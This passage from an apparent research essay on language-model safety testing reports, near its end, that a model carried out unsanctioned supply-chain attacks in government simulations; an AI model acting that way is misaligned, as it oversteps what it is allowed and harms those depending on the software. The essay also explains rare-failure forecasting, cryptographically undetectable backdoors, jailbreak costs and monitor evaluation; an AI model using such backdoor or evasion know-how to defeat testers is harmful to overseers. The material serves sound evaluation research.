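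In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-ran the comparison with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate them. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. It keeps the internal values that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the values pass each of seven stages, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

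When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. A tester who mainly fears false reassurance might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate. Both methods have so far handled only single tokens and small models, and both make assumptions about internal values that real text may not satisfy.

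Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models by extrapolating from prompts that had not yet produced the failure. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.
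4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, where n is much larger than m.
5. Convert that score back to a probability.

If the line has slope a and intercept b, the last two steps are

$$-\ln n = a\psi_n + b, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

Suppose that one prompt in 10 has a probability above 10⁻⁹ of producing a harmful answer, and one in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it goes from 9 to 6, then to 4, 2.7 and 1.8. The worst of 100 test prompts would then produce a harmful answer about once in a million tries, and the worst of 100,000 would do so about 1.7% of the time.

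Jones and colleagues tested this on versions of Claude, with prompts asking about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

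Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. These assumptions suit the risk from heavy ordinary use, where a failure with a probability of one in a billion would happen about once in every billion queries. They are much less suitable for a determined attacker, who can deliberately send inputs that would otherwise be rare. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that optimisation has the opposite problem of finding failures too rare to occur in practice.

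We can sometimes estimate how likely a model is to produce an output even when we can't find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit output. No known method can find an input that produces a particular output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, one in 2^256.

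### Planted failures that no practical search can find

Search and estimation may both be unable to find some failures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a loan classifier for a bank. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

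"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes one way to add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can create one. The altered model checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the output the key holder wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.

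This result assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the tester uses only polynomial-time algorithms, and that the tester can run the model but not inspect it. Someone with access to the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training method but replaces some of its random numbers with carefully chosen ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proofs cover two simple kinds of model (one based on random wave-like features, the other a network with a single hidden layer) but not today's language models.

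Suppose that a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in it. The backdoored method would produce a classifier on which a small change to any input causes an error, and no efficient test could tell this classifier from a robust one. Every efficient search would have a recall of almost zero for these errors, so by Bayes' rule an empty result would leave the tester's opinion almost unchanged. An efficient method of proving robustness couldn't help either, because if it certified the robust classifier and correctly refused to certify the other, it would be telling them apart.

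These results are about deliberate sabotage and don't show that ordinary training produces such failures, so they matter most to someone who buys a model from an untrusted developer. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to each input. This works only if the user knows a limit on how much the attacker changes the input.

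Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a more common type of backdoor can't have this kind of protection. In this type, the attacker influences training only through the labels on the training examples, which teach the model to respond to a hidden pattern. A defender with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and obtain a program that recognises the pattern. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger to begin with, so the proof doesn't help a tester whose search has found none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor from detecting that one exists.

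### Whether cost matters more than existence

One could object that this standard is too high. Encryption is useful even though trying every key would break it, because no attacker can do that in practice. A language model might likewise be safe enough if finding a failure took more money or skill than any attacker has.

Nasr and colleagues set no firm limit on how much computation their attacks could use, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked rather than how hard it was to break. They accept that real systems can rely on attacks needing too much computation. But breaking good encryption needs more computation than any existing technology can supply, and they don't regard a defence as real protection if it can be broken in a few days on rented processors.

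A tester who wants to measure how much computing a successful attack requires still needs a good search. The computing used by the best known attack is only an upper bound on the minimum, just as accuracy under a known attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG needed about 20 minutes on one processor to attack a single request to a 7-billion-parameter model. At GCG's 5.5% success rate on R2D2, each successful attack would take about six hours of computing. An attacker who typed in the requests unchanged would have succeeded on about one in seven.

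Attackers can also share the cost of a search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a universal jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and works on 10,000 requests, it costs $5 per request, and people who copy it pay nothing for the search. If a model has a planted backdoor, the tester cannot find the failure by searching, but someone who holds the key can trigger it with almost no effort.

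The effort needed to find a failure is still the more useful measure when the concern is deliberate misuse, because a developer can compare it with what an attacker would gain. It is less relevant when ordinary users cause failures by accident, since they aren't looking for them, or when a single failure would be a disaster.

### What evaluations in 2026 report

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterpart to HarmBench from MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of answers judged unsafe rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

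The overall figures average over large differences between categories and models. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, but only from 14.06% to 16.05% for suicide and self-harm. Violent crime, which had a much lower rate with plain requests, therefore had a slightly higher one under attack. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or that the judge may have failed to understand their answers.

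The report is open about its limits, which makes it possible to compare it with the four premises.

| Premise | What the benchmark provides | What it leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Single text messages using known techniques | Conversations, images and agents with tools |
| Search | Eleven attacks in the final results, none adapted to the model | How many existing failures these attacks find |
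| Recognition | A comparison of the judge with people | How often the judge is wrong on the benchmark's own answers |
| Budget | The same procedure for every model | What an attacker could do with repeated, adaptive tries |

On 859 answers that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If a search produced only one harmful answer, that miss rate would cut the search's effective recall from 90% to 75%. If the probability of a failure was 50% before the search, an empty result would then lower it to 20% instead of 9%.

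But these error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, however few were, but this judge reported only 18.65% under attack. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than the rest, so nobody can use these rates to correct the published results. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on whether they were unsafe, but only one person labelled each of the others.

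Maple and colleagues keep the exact attacks secret to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training against them. R2D2 shows why the second reason matters. But outside readers then can't check whether a low success rate comes from a robust model or a badly implemented attack, although authorised auditors can see the details.

Some developers have relied on similar fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues list 2025 publications from xAI and the Llama team among the evaluations that reused known jailbreaks or prompt injections. Such a test can show that a model resists known attacks, but it provides almost no support for the premises about search and budget when an attacker can try something new.

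In September 2026 government testers at AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These failures occurred whether or not the premises about an unsuccessful search hold, but different simulations could change the comparison between models. In November AISI published a case study on testing monitors, which watch AI models for harmful behaviour. It found that the choice of attack policy, the simulated attacker's strategy, can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable.
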